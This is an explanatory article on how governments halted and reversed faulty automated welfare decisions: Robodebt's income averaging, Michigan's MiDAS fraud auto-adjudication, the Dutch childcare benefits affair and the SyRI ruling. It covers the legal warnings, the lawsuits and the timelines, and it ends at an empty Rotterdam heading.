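# Reversing failed automated welfare systems: Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and related cases

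## How three welfare systems came to make wrong decisions

Welfare agencies decide who qualifies for a payment, how much each person gets and who has to pay money back. Since the early 2010s, several governments have handed part of that work to software. Some later found that very large numbers of the resulting decisions were wrong or unlawful, and had to reverse them. Three of these cases have long public records: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the MiDAS system in the US state of Michigan, and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands.

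Robodebt was a debt-collection scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran through Centrelink, its benefits programme, from July 2015 to November 2019. The department compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with those their employers had reported to the tax office, and demanded money where the two appeared to show an overpayment. When it approved a class-action settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them (Murphy, 2021, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*).

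The scheme began as a savings measure. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, traced it to a welfare package in the May 2015 budget. The government expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by matching income records, according to the Commission passage quoted in Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Later budgets enlarged the scheme, which probably explains why AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives a higher figure of A$4.7 billion in promised savings. The same article puts the savings delivered at A$406 million and the cost at A$971 million. The scheme lost about A$565 million by the Commission's calculations, which a government minister read out in Shorten's *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

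From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to issue fraud findings without human review against people who had claimed unemployment benefit. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Carr's University of Michigan case summary, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state paid US$47 million for the system. Carr lists its aims as efficiency, less fraud and more revenue, but does not give a savings target like the Australian one.

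In the Netherlands, the benefits office of the Tax and Customs Administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From the mid-2000s until 2019, it demanded that parents repay whole years of the allowance because of small faults in their paperwork. Enforcement hardened in 2013, after a scandal in which gangs used Bulgarian nationals to collect Dutch benefits, and the cabinet expected the money recovered to cover the cost of the extra enforcement. That year the office also began using a statistical model to help choose whose claims to check. Early official estimates put the number of wronged parents at around 26,000, but the total passed 40,000 as the state worked through their claims.

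### Decisions, scores and the steps of a reversal

Robodebt and MiDAS were automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or largely determines an official decision about a person. The Dutch model produced risk scores, which rank people for investigation but do not decide their cases. If an agency switches off a risk score, its officials keep the same powers and only need another way to choose files, whereas switching off an automated decision system leaves the agency with a queue of cases and possibly nobody to decide them.

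Switching off a system is only the start. The halt is the date on which a system stops making or shaping new decisions, and it does not help someone who received a debt notice the week before. A government may also withdraw the system's decision authority but keep the software running for other work, such as matching records. Decision authority is the power to issue a decision that binds a person, which an official can hold or a government can delegate to software.

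The agency then has to undo the old decisions. In a bulk cancellation, it undoes every decision of a defined class without examining each case. In an individual re-review, a person reassesses each past decision on its own file, which takes far longer and needs staff who know how to do it. The agency therefore needs restaffing, which means rebuilding its fallback capacity (the staff, skills, records and procedures for doing the work without the automated system). Restitution returns what the state wrongly took, with or without interest, and compensation pays for harm beyond that sum, such as a lost home or a psychiatric illness. These steps can happen years apart, and a government can complete some of them and never attempt the others.

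### Robodebt and income averaging

Recipients of the Australian benefits in question report what they earned in each fortnight. Murphy explains that since July 2010 the legal income test has applied to each fortnight separately, so a person with irregular work may be entitled to a different amount each time. Tax records instead show the total an employer reported for a period of employment, which may be a whole year. To compare these records with fortnightly earnings, the department used income averaging. It spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as what the person had earned in each.

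An example with round numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 with no earnings, on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Suppose also that a recipient can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit falls (the "free area"), and that each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents (the "taper"). This person has reported everything correctly and is entitled to the full A$500 in every fortnight on benefit.

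The tax record shows income of A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. At that income, the benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight, to A$50. Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment is 450 × 13 = A$5,850. The person was not overpaid, even though the annual income figure is correct.

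The example depends on the tax record lacking the correct end date for the job. The department averaged income over the period of employment in the tax data, so the right end date would have put all the income in the first half of the year and produced no debt. Records did not always have the right date. In *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), described a Ms H, who had left an employer in November 2010, moved away and then claimed benefit. The tax data showed her working there for the entire financial year. She received a debt notice for A$5,874.53, and the department eventually reduced the debt to zero. Correct dates did not protect casual workers, whose pay rose and fell within a single job. Students were also badly placed. An expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission pointed out on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy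 that the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, so a student's earnings are seldom spread evenly through either.

Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour, as Glenn noted. Under the same benefit rules, suppose a person on benefit all year earns A$200 in every second fortnight and forgets to report it. The true overpayment is A$50 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$650. Averaged, the income is A$100 a fortnight, exactly the free area, so the calculation shows no overpayment. These errors did not balance out across the population, because the system sent a letter only where the comparison pointed to an overpayment, and errors against recipients became demands. When the Ombudsman's office asked how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department replied that it had done no modelling.

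Checking the estimates could have stopped wrong ones from becoming wrong debts, and before Robodebt staff usually did check. The department had matched its records against tax data since 2004 and found roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated about 20,000 of them, the ones that looked riskiest, and could use statutory powers to get pay records directly from employers. They left the rest alone because manual investigation cost too much. For 2016–17 the department planned about 783,000 interventions, nearly forty times as many. Much of the expected efficiency came from no longer asking employers for records, so recipients had to find the evidence themselves.

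The system automatically sent the person a letter saying that the tax office's information differed from what they had told Centrelink and asking them to confirm or update it by a set date. If the person did not reply or gave too little evidence, the system recalculated the benefit as if their earlier fortnightly reports were false and they had earned the tax-office total in equal instalments. It then sent a second letter stating a debt. If the person did not pay, the government could take tax refunds, draw money from a bank account or go to court. In the early months, the system also added a ten per cent recovery fee if the person did not reply.

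So the burden of proof fell on recipients, who often needed payslips from years earlier to show that they had not been overpaid. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, but the tax office requires people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Some employers had closed, including that of Mr S, a casual security guard whose case Glenn describes. He accepted the tax office's figure online because it was correct for the year, without knowing that he was agreeing to have his income averaged. His debt of A$3,777.43 later fell to zero. Ms D had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not find where to enter them. The system calculated a debt of A$2,203.24, which a specialist cut to A$332.21 after reading her payslips.

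The letters made this harder than necessary. Until January 2017 they left out the compliance helpline's telephone number and did not say that people could ask for more time. They asked people to "confirm" their income, and someone who saw a correct annual total could reasonably do so. A recipient who had moved house might first hear of the debt from a collection agency.

Glenn nevertheless declared himself satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". That qualification is crucial, because a debt can be calculated correctly from the information on file and still be wrong if that information is an average and the legal test concerns a particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the department used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act. Beach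 records that the Commission also found that the report had been procured by deception involving the Department of Social Services, the ministry responsible for welfare policy. The report's case studies are more reliable than its verdict on accuracy.

The code did what officials had asked of it, so very little of this was a software fault. For the first year staff did much of the work by hand. From July 2015 they handled 100,000 discrepancies using the approach that the department was preparing to automate, and the automated version was not fully rolled out until September 2016. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A minute to ministers in February 2015 repeated that the law would need to change. The proposal sent to Cabinet some weeks later left out the word "averaging" and falsely stated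 that the way of assessing income would not change. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefit decisions, had rejected averaged tax data as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases, and the government had neither followed those rulings nor appealed them. In her preface, reproduced in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme’s legality".

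Automation increased the volume of cases and removed the conversation with an officer. Under the manual version of 2015, everyone who replied spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and make a judgement. Glenn thought that when the department moved people online, it failed to see how much the process depended on those officers.

### MiDAS and the presumption of fraud

Michigan's system went further by accusing people of dishonesty as well as billing them. The 2008 recession had hit the state hard. Unemployment had peaked at 15.3 per cent, and the unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. According to Carr, the state's auditor had also found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency wanted a system that would find fraud and impose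 penalties for it.

MiDAS compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers had reported, and opened a fraud case when the two did not match. The claimant might have lied, but the mismatch could equally come from an employer's typing error or a disagreement over why someone had left a job. Often it came from the same averaging error as in Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread a quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned US$5,200 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, was laid off and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned US$400 in every week, including the weeks on benefits.

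The software then sent the person a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information to get benefits. They had about ten days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped opening once they were back at work. If no answer came, or the answer did not satisfy the programmed rules, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud with no human review, a practice known as auto-adjudication. Fraud requires intent, but the evidence of intent was often that a person had not replied to a message they had never seen. When claimants began to contest the findings, their lawyers discovered that the agency had no other evidence to offer.

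A fraud finding had much heavier consequences than an ordinary overpayment because Michigan law at the time set the fraud penalty at four times the overpaid amount for all but small sums, plus interest. A person whom the software flagged for fraudulently receiving US$3,000 owed that sum and a US$12,000 penalty, or US$15,000 before interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

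The agency also used MiDAS for a six-year "look back" over old claims, so some of the disputed claims dated from 2007, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (2017). Old claims were especially ill-suited to a rule that treated a failure to respond as guilt, because the older the claim, the more likely the person had moved, changed their email address and thrown away the papers.

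The 93 per cent error rate quoted in nearly every account of MiDAS covers only fraud findings that no human had reviewed. The state acknowledged that rate, according to the Detroit Free Press. Accounts often omit this limit, and Carr writes only that the system's error rate reached 93 per cent. The figure does not apply to all unemployment claimants, or even to everyone the agency accused of fraud in those years. The agency made about 50,000 fraud findings between October 2013 and August 2015. By February 2017, with the review still going on, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of them, some 40 per cent, were false. If those reversals came from the fully automated group, a 93 per cent error rate implies that the group numbered roughly 22,000. An attorney for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to be entitled to a reversal in the end.

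The 93 per cent figure covers only wrong findings of fraud, not wrong findings of overpayment. A claimant who misunderstood a form might have been overpaid without committing fraud, and would count as an error while still owing the original sum. This makes the figure slightly less damning, but more than nine in ten of the fraud findings it covers were still wrong.

Michigan's MiDAS is the only one of the three cases in which software directly did most of the damage. People wrote the rules and the legislature set the penalties, but for nearly two years the program had the authority to apply both, and no official reviewed a mismatch before it led to an accusation.

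### The Dutch childcare benefit

Dutch parents apply for the childcare allowance by estimating their income and the hours of care they will need. The benefits office uses these estimates to pay a monthly advance, which can cover most of a low-income family's bill. The parent pays the rest, known as the "own contribution". After the year ends, the office sets the final entitlement and settles the difference. Because people's hours and earnings change, any such system will recover some money, and low-income families may have to repay money they have already spent.

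The harm came from an all-or-nothing rule for calculating repayments. If parents could not show that they had paid their whole contribution, or if a contract lacked a signature, the office held that they were entitled to nothing for the year. For example, a family might have childcare costs of €12,000, an allowance of €10,000 and an own contribution of €2,000, but be able to prove only €1,500 of that contribution. The allowance covers five-sixths of the costs, so a proportional rule would grant €9,583 for the €11,500 the family could account for and recover €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family had to repay the full €10,000. Over several years, one family's debt could reach tens of thousands of euros, and if officials attributed it to intent or gross negligence, the family lost access to the standard payment plan.

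Benefits officials applied that rule, whose harshness came partly from the statute's text and partly from how people interpreted it. For years the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the officials' reading of the law. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the statute allowed proportionate decisions.

The office used software at an earlier point, to choose whom to check. From 2013 a risk classification model, trained on past applications for the allowance that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, gave each new application a score. The highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality, a use of nationality that the Dutch Data Protection Authority later found to be unlawful and discriminatory. The official still had to decide each case,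 but a high score came without reasons, and someone who opens a file that a computer has marked as suspicious tends to look for what is wrong with it.

The tax administration also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, roughly "fraud signalling facility"), which was a database with no model in it. Officials entered suspicions about people, sometimes on thin grounds, and colleagues across the administration could consult them. The list grew to about 270,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were on it and so couldn't get themselves removed. Being listed could lead to closer checks or the refusal of a payment arrangement, and an untested suspicion could affect how officials handled a person's later tax matters.

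Most of the harm in the Dutch case came from the law and from officials' decisions. The advance-payment design created the debts, the all-or-nothing rule made them ruinous, and judges upheld the rule. Some of the families who suffered most were not selected by a risk score. From 2013, an anti-fraud team targeted whole childcare agencies on suspicion of fraud, and the benefits office stopped payments to their clients as a group. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee of inquiry blamed the cabinet, the tax administration, parliament and the administrative courts.

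The model played a smaller but real part. It disproportionately directed officials to people without Dutch nationality, and so helped determine which families were held to a rule that hardly anyone's paperwork could satisfy. If the office had selected families at random, it would have caught different ones, but each family with a missing receipt would still have faced the same bill.

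## How the systems were stopped, and how long it took

Australian government lawyers doubted the legality of income averaging in November 2014, and the government stopped relying on it alone five years later, in November 2019. The Netherlands ended its all-or-nothing rule in December 2019, about ten years after the first legal advice in favour of a milder rule. Michigan took less than six months, counting from a federal lawsuit in the spring of 2015, the earliest dated challenge in the main accounts of the case. But a lawsuit is usually a late warning, and by then MiDAS had been issuing fraud findings for about a year and a half.

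### Robodebt: warnings from 2014 to 2017

The in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services gave their advice in November 2014, eight months before Robodebt began, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an LSJ article for Australian lawyers. The government could have tried to change the law. But according to the Royal Commission's overview chapter, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Parliament would have had to rewrite the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and the Commission was certain that such a bill would have met opposition.

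Officials chose to leave averaging out of the Cabinet proposal. During the drafting, Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

The public learned of the problem two years later. In September 2016, the Department of Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, and by Christmas the press was carrying many stories about people asked to repay debts they did not owe. Andrew Wilkie, an independent member of parliament, took his constituents' complaints to ministers and the Ombudsman. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, told the minister in a letter that averaging was producing wrong figures and that debt collection often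 began without warning.

In January 2017, the department paused the online system to fix some of the problems people had reported. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers instead told the media they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it.

The Ombudsman's investigation could have turned the pause into a permanent halt, since it covered the scheme's legality as well as its letters. The Department of Social Services obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" when a person had provided no information. The lawyer cited no statute or case for this. In practice, averaging was hardly a last resort. According to Department of Human Services figures, by 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone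 through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

Officials gave the Ombudsman the new opinion but not the one from 2014. When his office pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion and said the process had since changed because recipients could now correct the tax data. But the plan had always allowed this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, one of the officials involved, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but judged there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

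The Ombudsman left the question of legal authority out of his April 2017 report, and the department restarted the system. Ministers and officials then cited the report against anyone who questioned the scheme, including a Senate committee that had made adverse findings. In 2018, the Ombudsman's office raised the legality of averaging again. The department replied that it was using the best available evidence, and dissuaded the office from mentioning the issue in a 2019 follow-up report.

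### How settling individual cases protected Robodebt

When the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a debt because it rested on averaging, the department complied in that person's case, usually by looking for other evidence, but kept averaging other people's income. Under its arrangements with the Department of Social Services, it should have referred these decisions for possible appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which could have settled the legal point. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so people appealing a debt had little chance of learning that others had already won with the same argument.

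In mid-2018, the department did refer one decision, in which a tribunal member had relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. The Department of Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered in August 2018, the firm advised that the law did not permit the government to work out entitlements by averaging tax data. The government neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

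Two recipients took the matter to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government solicitors told the department in March that averaging could not establish a debt for someone whose fortnightly income varied. Rather than defend averaging and get a ruling, the department recalculated the debt from other evidence, reduced it to nil and hoped the case would end. Because a court has little left to decide once a person owes nothing, the department could give up one debt and keep using the method that had produced hundreds of thousands of others.

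This tactic eventually failed because the solicitors had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior barrister, for an opinion. In September 2019, he advised that averaged tax data could not support a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. With both sides' consent, the court declared that averaged tax data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed, so the judge did not have to decide a contested argument about averaging in *Amato* either.

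On 19 November 2019, about two months after the Solicitor-General's advice and shortly before the *Amato* settlement became final, the Minister for Government Services announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averaged data. The Solicitor-General had told the government much the same thing as its in-house lawyers had in 2014, but officials could no longer shelve the advice because *Amato* was already before the court. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the end of the scheme in 2020, probably because the government did not announce until May of that year that it would cancel and refund the old debts.

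### Michigan: the halt came before the settlement

Appeals gave little warning of the problem in Michigan because many people did not know there was a finding to appeal. David Vela, one of those accused, said in an interview quoted by Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address and treated him as having defaulted.

In 2015, three men sued the state for damages, in what became the *Bauserman* class action. The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center in Detroit and seven people accused of fraud also sued that year in federal court, seeking changes to the agency's practices but no money. They filed in the spring, according to WSWS (2017), a socialist news site. The agency ended auto-adjudication that August, 23 months after it had begun, and started requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. The State of Michigan (2023) used 31 August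 2015 as the cut-off for automated findings when it set out who could claim compensation.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits prompted the halt, but the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) gives no reason for it. The agency says there that it has conducted its investigations "consistent with U.S. Department of Labor standards" since 2015. This may reflect federal pressure, but the evidence is thin. The agency also did not defend the automated findings in that statement, beyond a general promise to stay vigilant because fraud hurts residents and employers.

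The state kept fighting the federal case for about 17 months after the halt. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told the Detroit Free Press that officials and the attorney general's office had denied the problem "for too long". Much of the February 2017 settlement made binding what the agency was already doing, which had some value because an agency can quietly drop a reform it adopted on its own. The agency also had to stop collecting from people with fraud findings from the period, and report to the plaintiffs for two years on its review of old cases and on new fraud findings. It promised to keep obtaining wage records from employers that let it assign earnings to particular weeks, which would avoid the error of spreading a quarter's pay evenly.

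### The Netherlands: a rule the courts had approved

The Dutch benefits office was told of a milder option before it adopted the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009, it asked the State Advocate, the government's legal adviser, whether it could reduce a parent's allowance to zero if the parent had not paid their own contribution. He replied that it could set a lower allowance and should assess each case on its merits, though he considered the all-or-nothing reading of the law "arguable". According to the Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee's *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the office chose that reading because it thought it was dealing with fraudsters. It then defended the reading in court, and the Council of State upheld it.

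The Dutch office sought a ruling on its policy of full recovery and won, whereas the Australian department had avoided a ruling on averaging. The win made the Dutch policy much harder to change. In late 2012, officials advised Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, not to reclaim every year's allowance from parents at the childcare agency De Appelbloesem, because of the consequences for the families and the risk of bad publicity. On 19 December, the Council of State upheld full recovery in another ruling. The officials then told Weekers that full recovery was his only legal option, and he accepted this.

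Officials continued to raise concerns. In August 2013, some at the Ministry of Social Affairs thought full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known that the "free childcare" offered to them broke the rules. In late 2014, the tax administration proposed reclaiming only the contribution a parent had failed to pay. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported the proposal, but officials at Social Affairs did not want a change, and it lapsed in 2015. The Ministry of Finance ran the allowance and Social Affairs was responsible for its rules, but neither took responsibility for the result.

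The office also had a financial reason to keep recovering money, because the extra enforcement had to pay for itself by bringing in €25 million a year. Its managers ran the organisation on that basis until 2019.

The most direct internal warning concerned the CAF 11 investigation, in which the office had stopped payments to several hundred families although investigators found no evidence of fraud at their childcare agency. In March 2017, the office's technical coordinator told its management team in a memo that the office had made errors and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow this advice, and nobody passed it to Wiebes. The memo became public only in autumn 2020, after repeated questions from parliament.

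The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion in August 2017 and recommended apologies and compensation. The following month, the government told parliament that there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer Wiebes later described under oath as idiotic. Officials told the next junior finance minister, Menno Snel, that the office had already changed how it stopped payments to groups, and he took CAF 11 to be an isolated case that the office had dealt with. Members of parliament asked more questions in 2018, and the government promised to explore proportionate repayments, but the work never really started.

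Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws finally got the tax administration to reconsider the case. On 4 June 2019, Snel realised that the grounds for treating the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters had been too weak, and that one missing document could cost a family several years of benefits. He still let compulsory debt recovery continue in similar cases until early November, when parliament insisted that he suspend it. The cabinet could easily afford to compensate the CAF 11 parents, but had put it off because it feared the legal risks and the cost of setting a precedent.

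On 9 October 2019, Snel and his counterpart at Social Affairs decided to work out a system of proportionate repayments. The Council of State abandoned its earlier case law on 23 October, and a decree ended the all-or-nothing rule on 25 December. The decree came 28 months after the Ombudsman's report and almost seven months after Snel understood the problem.

The parliamentary inquiry's report came out on 17 December 2020, almost a year after this halt, so the inquiry did not cause it. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee examined what ministers and senior officials had known, and its remit excluded the blacklist and the use of nationality in risk scores. One minister had already quit over the scandal in 2019, as The Independent reported, and the inquiry led the whole cabinet to resign in January 2021. Most ministers stayed on as caretakers, according to NL Times' *Top officials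 lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021).

### What makes governments cancel automated systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers a much larger group of cancellations. The team, from a research group called the Data Justice Lab, asked researchers and civil society organisations for examples of systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled, and searched news stories, government documents and other websites. They found 61 in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, including 12 in welfare and benefits. They studied 12 systems in detail, including Robodebt and MiDAS. Their Dutch welfare case was SyRI, a fraud-detection system that a court found to violate human rights in 2020.

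For each of the 61 systems, they recorded every factor that had influenced the decision, so one system can appear in several rows.

| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government agency's concern about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
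| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

These counts probably overstate the role of the press and campaigners, because the researchers found many of their cases through news coverage and civil society groups. They could easily have missed systems that agencies dropped quietly. The study also didn't compare these cases with systems that governments kept despite similar criticism, so it cannot show how often any of these pressures works.

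The most common factor in the table came from inside government, but poor performance alone did not stop Robodebt. Australian officials knew the online system had failed and the scheme would never reach its promised savings, yet they hired temporary staff to keep it going. Internal warnings had little effect in Australia or the Netherlands, because the lawyers and officials who gave them could not stop the systems themselves, and their superiors could ignore them without immediate consequences. In the Netherlands, journalists and members of parliament made it politically harder to continue. In Australia, a lawsuit did more, because it forced the government to look for a legal defence of averaging, and the government had none.

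Part of the difference lies in when governments cancelled the systems. Of the 61, only 31 were already in use. Another 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, and public bodies dropped the remaining 12 during development or after a pilot. An agency can drop a pilot that works badly without having to admit that it has wronged thousands of people. Among the 31 systems in use, Redden and colleagues found critical or investigative media coverage in 17 cases and attributed 18 cancellations to a government review or legal challenge.

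Legal action was especially common in welfare. Of the 19 cases classed as legal action, nine were city council bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Six of the other ten concerned welfare, and those six were half of all the welfare systems in the study.

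## How Dutch welfare risk scoring was ended: SyRI, Rotterdam and Amsterdam

A lawsuit also ended SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, "system risk indication"), the Dutch national government's tool for finding people who might be cheating on benefits, allowances or taxes. Rotterdam and Amsterdam built their own welfare risk models. Rotterdam suspended its model after a critical audit, and Amsterdam abandoned its after a trial on real applicants. All three systems produced only risk scores, so officials still had to choose whom to investigate after the systems ended, and the new method could be as unfair as the old one.

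### SyRI in court

Dutch agencies linked their files to look for benefit fraud long before SyRI had its own legal basis. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), a project launched in 2005 used water companies' consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014, 22 of 160 joint anti-fraud projects used SyRI or a precursor. Legislation authorised SyRI from January 2014, and the government started five projects under that legislation.

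A project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs to combine their data. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits, fines and whether a person had health insurance. A data agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer ones, and produced a "potential hit" when the total reached a cut-off. The agency then decoded the hits, and analysts at the labour inspectorate decided which ones warranted a risk report.

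Warning signs included two people on benefits registering at different addresses while apparently living together, and someone having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. A risk report could stay on a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask to see it. The person concerned was told about it only if they asked or an investigation followed.

In March 2018, a coalition sued the state, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM), two privacy groups, an association of psychotherapists and psychiatrists, a national council representing benefit recipients, and two well-known authors. The trade union federation FNV joined them. The court later ruled the claims of the recipients' council and the authors inadmissible but let the other organisations continue. Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme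 poverty, wrote to the court in support. In his letter, quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, he compared SyRI to inspectors knocking on every door in an area. The state confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference is based in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society", which includes being proportionate to the aim. The judges accepted much of the state's case, agreeing that benefit fraud was costly, that the government should use new technology against it, and that there was a pressing social need for legislation of this kind. The claimants had argued that SyRI's projects had produced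 little, but the judges held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the tool worked.

The state lost on proportionality, largely because it had kept the risk model secret. It told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree to compare existing facts, but the judges could not check this because the state refused to disclose the indicators, arguing that people might change their behaviour to avoid them. The judges also doubted that people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it, or even that the report existed. A model that draws on so much data and runs only in poor districts might also link fraud to low income or a migration background, and because of the secrecy the court could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated.

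The judges also objected to how much data the law allowed SyRI to use. They found it hard to imagine any kind of personal data that it could not process. Each participating body decided whether its own files were necessary, but no independent party had to examine the combined files before a project began.

On 5 February 2020, just over 22 months after the summons, the court declared that the provisions on SyRI, Section 65 of the law on work and income agencies and Chapter 5a of the accompanying decree, had no binding effect. It left Section 64 in place, so public bodies could still form alliances and exchange data to fight fraud. It held that risk profiling does not in itself breach Article 8, and declined to decide whether a SyRI risk report counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law. It also refused to order the state to publish its risk models or destroy the data it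 had collected. The government could therefore try again with a tool that disclosed more and had independent checks.

The government did not appeal. In the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), a letter to parliament dated 23 April, the junior minister, Tamara van Ark, conceded that SyRI had not proved efficient or effective, which the claimants had failed to establish in court. No projects were running, and no agency had asked for a new one for some time, so the government lost very little by giving up SyRI instead of appealing.

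Van Ark also wrote that risk-based checks would continue, as would the national steering group for intervention teams (LSI), which coordinated the joint anti-fraud projects. She planned to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards. She promised to look more widely at how welfare agencies used risk models, but did not mention in the letter testing whether the remaining checks fell more heavily on some groups.

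Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* gives reason to doubt how much the ruling changed. The investigative newsroom and the Dutch radio programme Argos obtained LSI project plans that mentioned a risk model for flagging suspicious addresses, and later confirmed that this was the model from the childcare benefits affair. Legal experts, including members of the coalition that had sued, concluded that the government had quietly continued SyRI-like practices. The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis, but the alliances and some of their methods did not depend on that basis.

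### The data-sharing law that followed

Less than a week after van Ark's letter, the government sent parliament a bill on data processing by partnerships (WGS, by its Dutch initials). The bill would give four existing partnerships a legal basis and let ministers create others by decree. The SyRI coalition was astonished by the timing. It argued in a letter to the cabinet, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), that the bill placed even fewer limits on the state than the SyRI legislation had.

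The bill did not specify who could join future partnerships, which could include private companies, or what data they could exchange. One permitted purpose was to combat large-scale or systematic misuse of public funds, which could cover welfare fraud. The Council of State, which also advises on legislation, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority had both said that a decree was not enough to settle such matters. The coalition also complained that there had been no public consultation on the four existing partnerships, because the government had added them to the bill only after receiving the Council of State's advice.

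Critics regard the WGS as a successor to SyRI because of these objections, but the law parliament eventually passed has a different focus. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes the act's four partnerships, which do not include the LSI, as healthcare and security bodies that work mainly on organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets. The act also requires partners to tell people when exchanging their data, according to the Dutch technology news site Computable, whereas under SyRI most people never found out.

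Parliament also limited the power to add partnerships through a second act, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (Staatsblad, 2024). The act gave Parliament a say over new partnerships, and a minister may act before Parliament does only in urgent cases, according to the Council of State's advice (Staatscourant, 2023). FNV and the recipients' council still feared that the law would lead to new benefits affairs. The WGS took effect on 1 March 2025 and appears to remain in force in 2026. It would resemble SyRI much more closely if the government used it to set up a partnership against welfare fraud.

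### Rotterdam: an audit and a suspension

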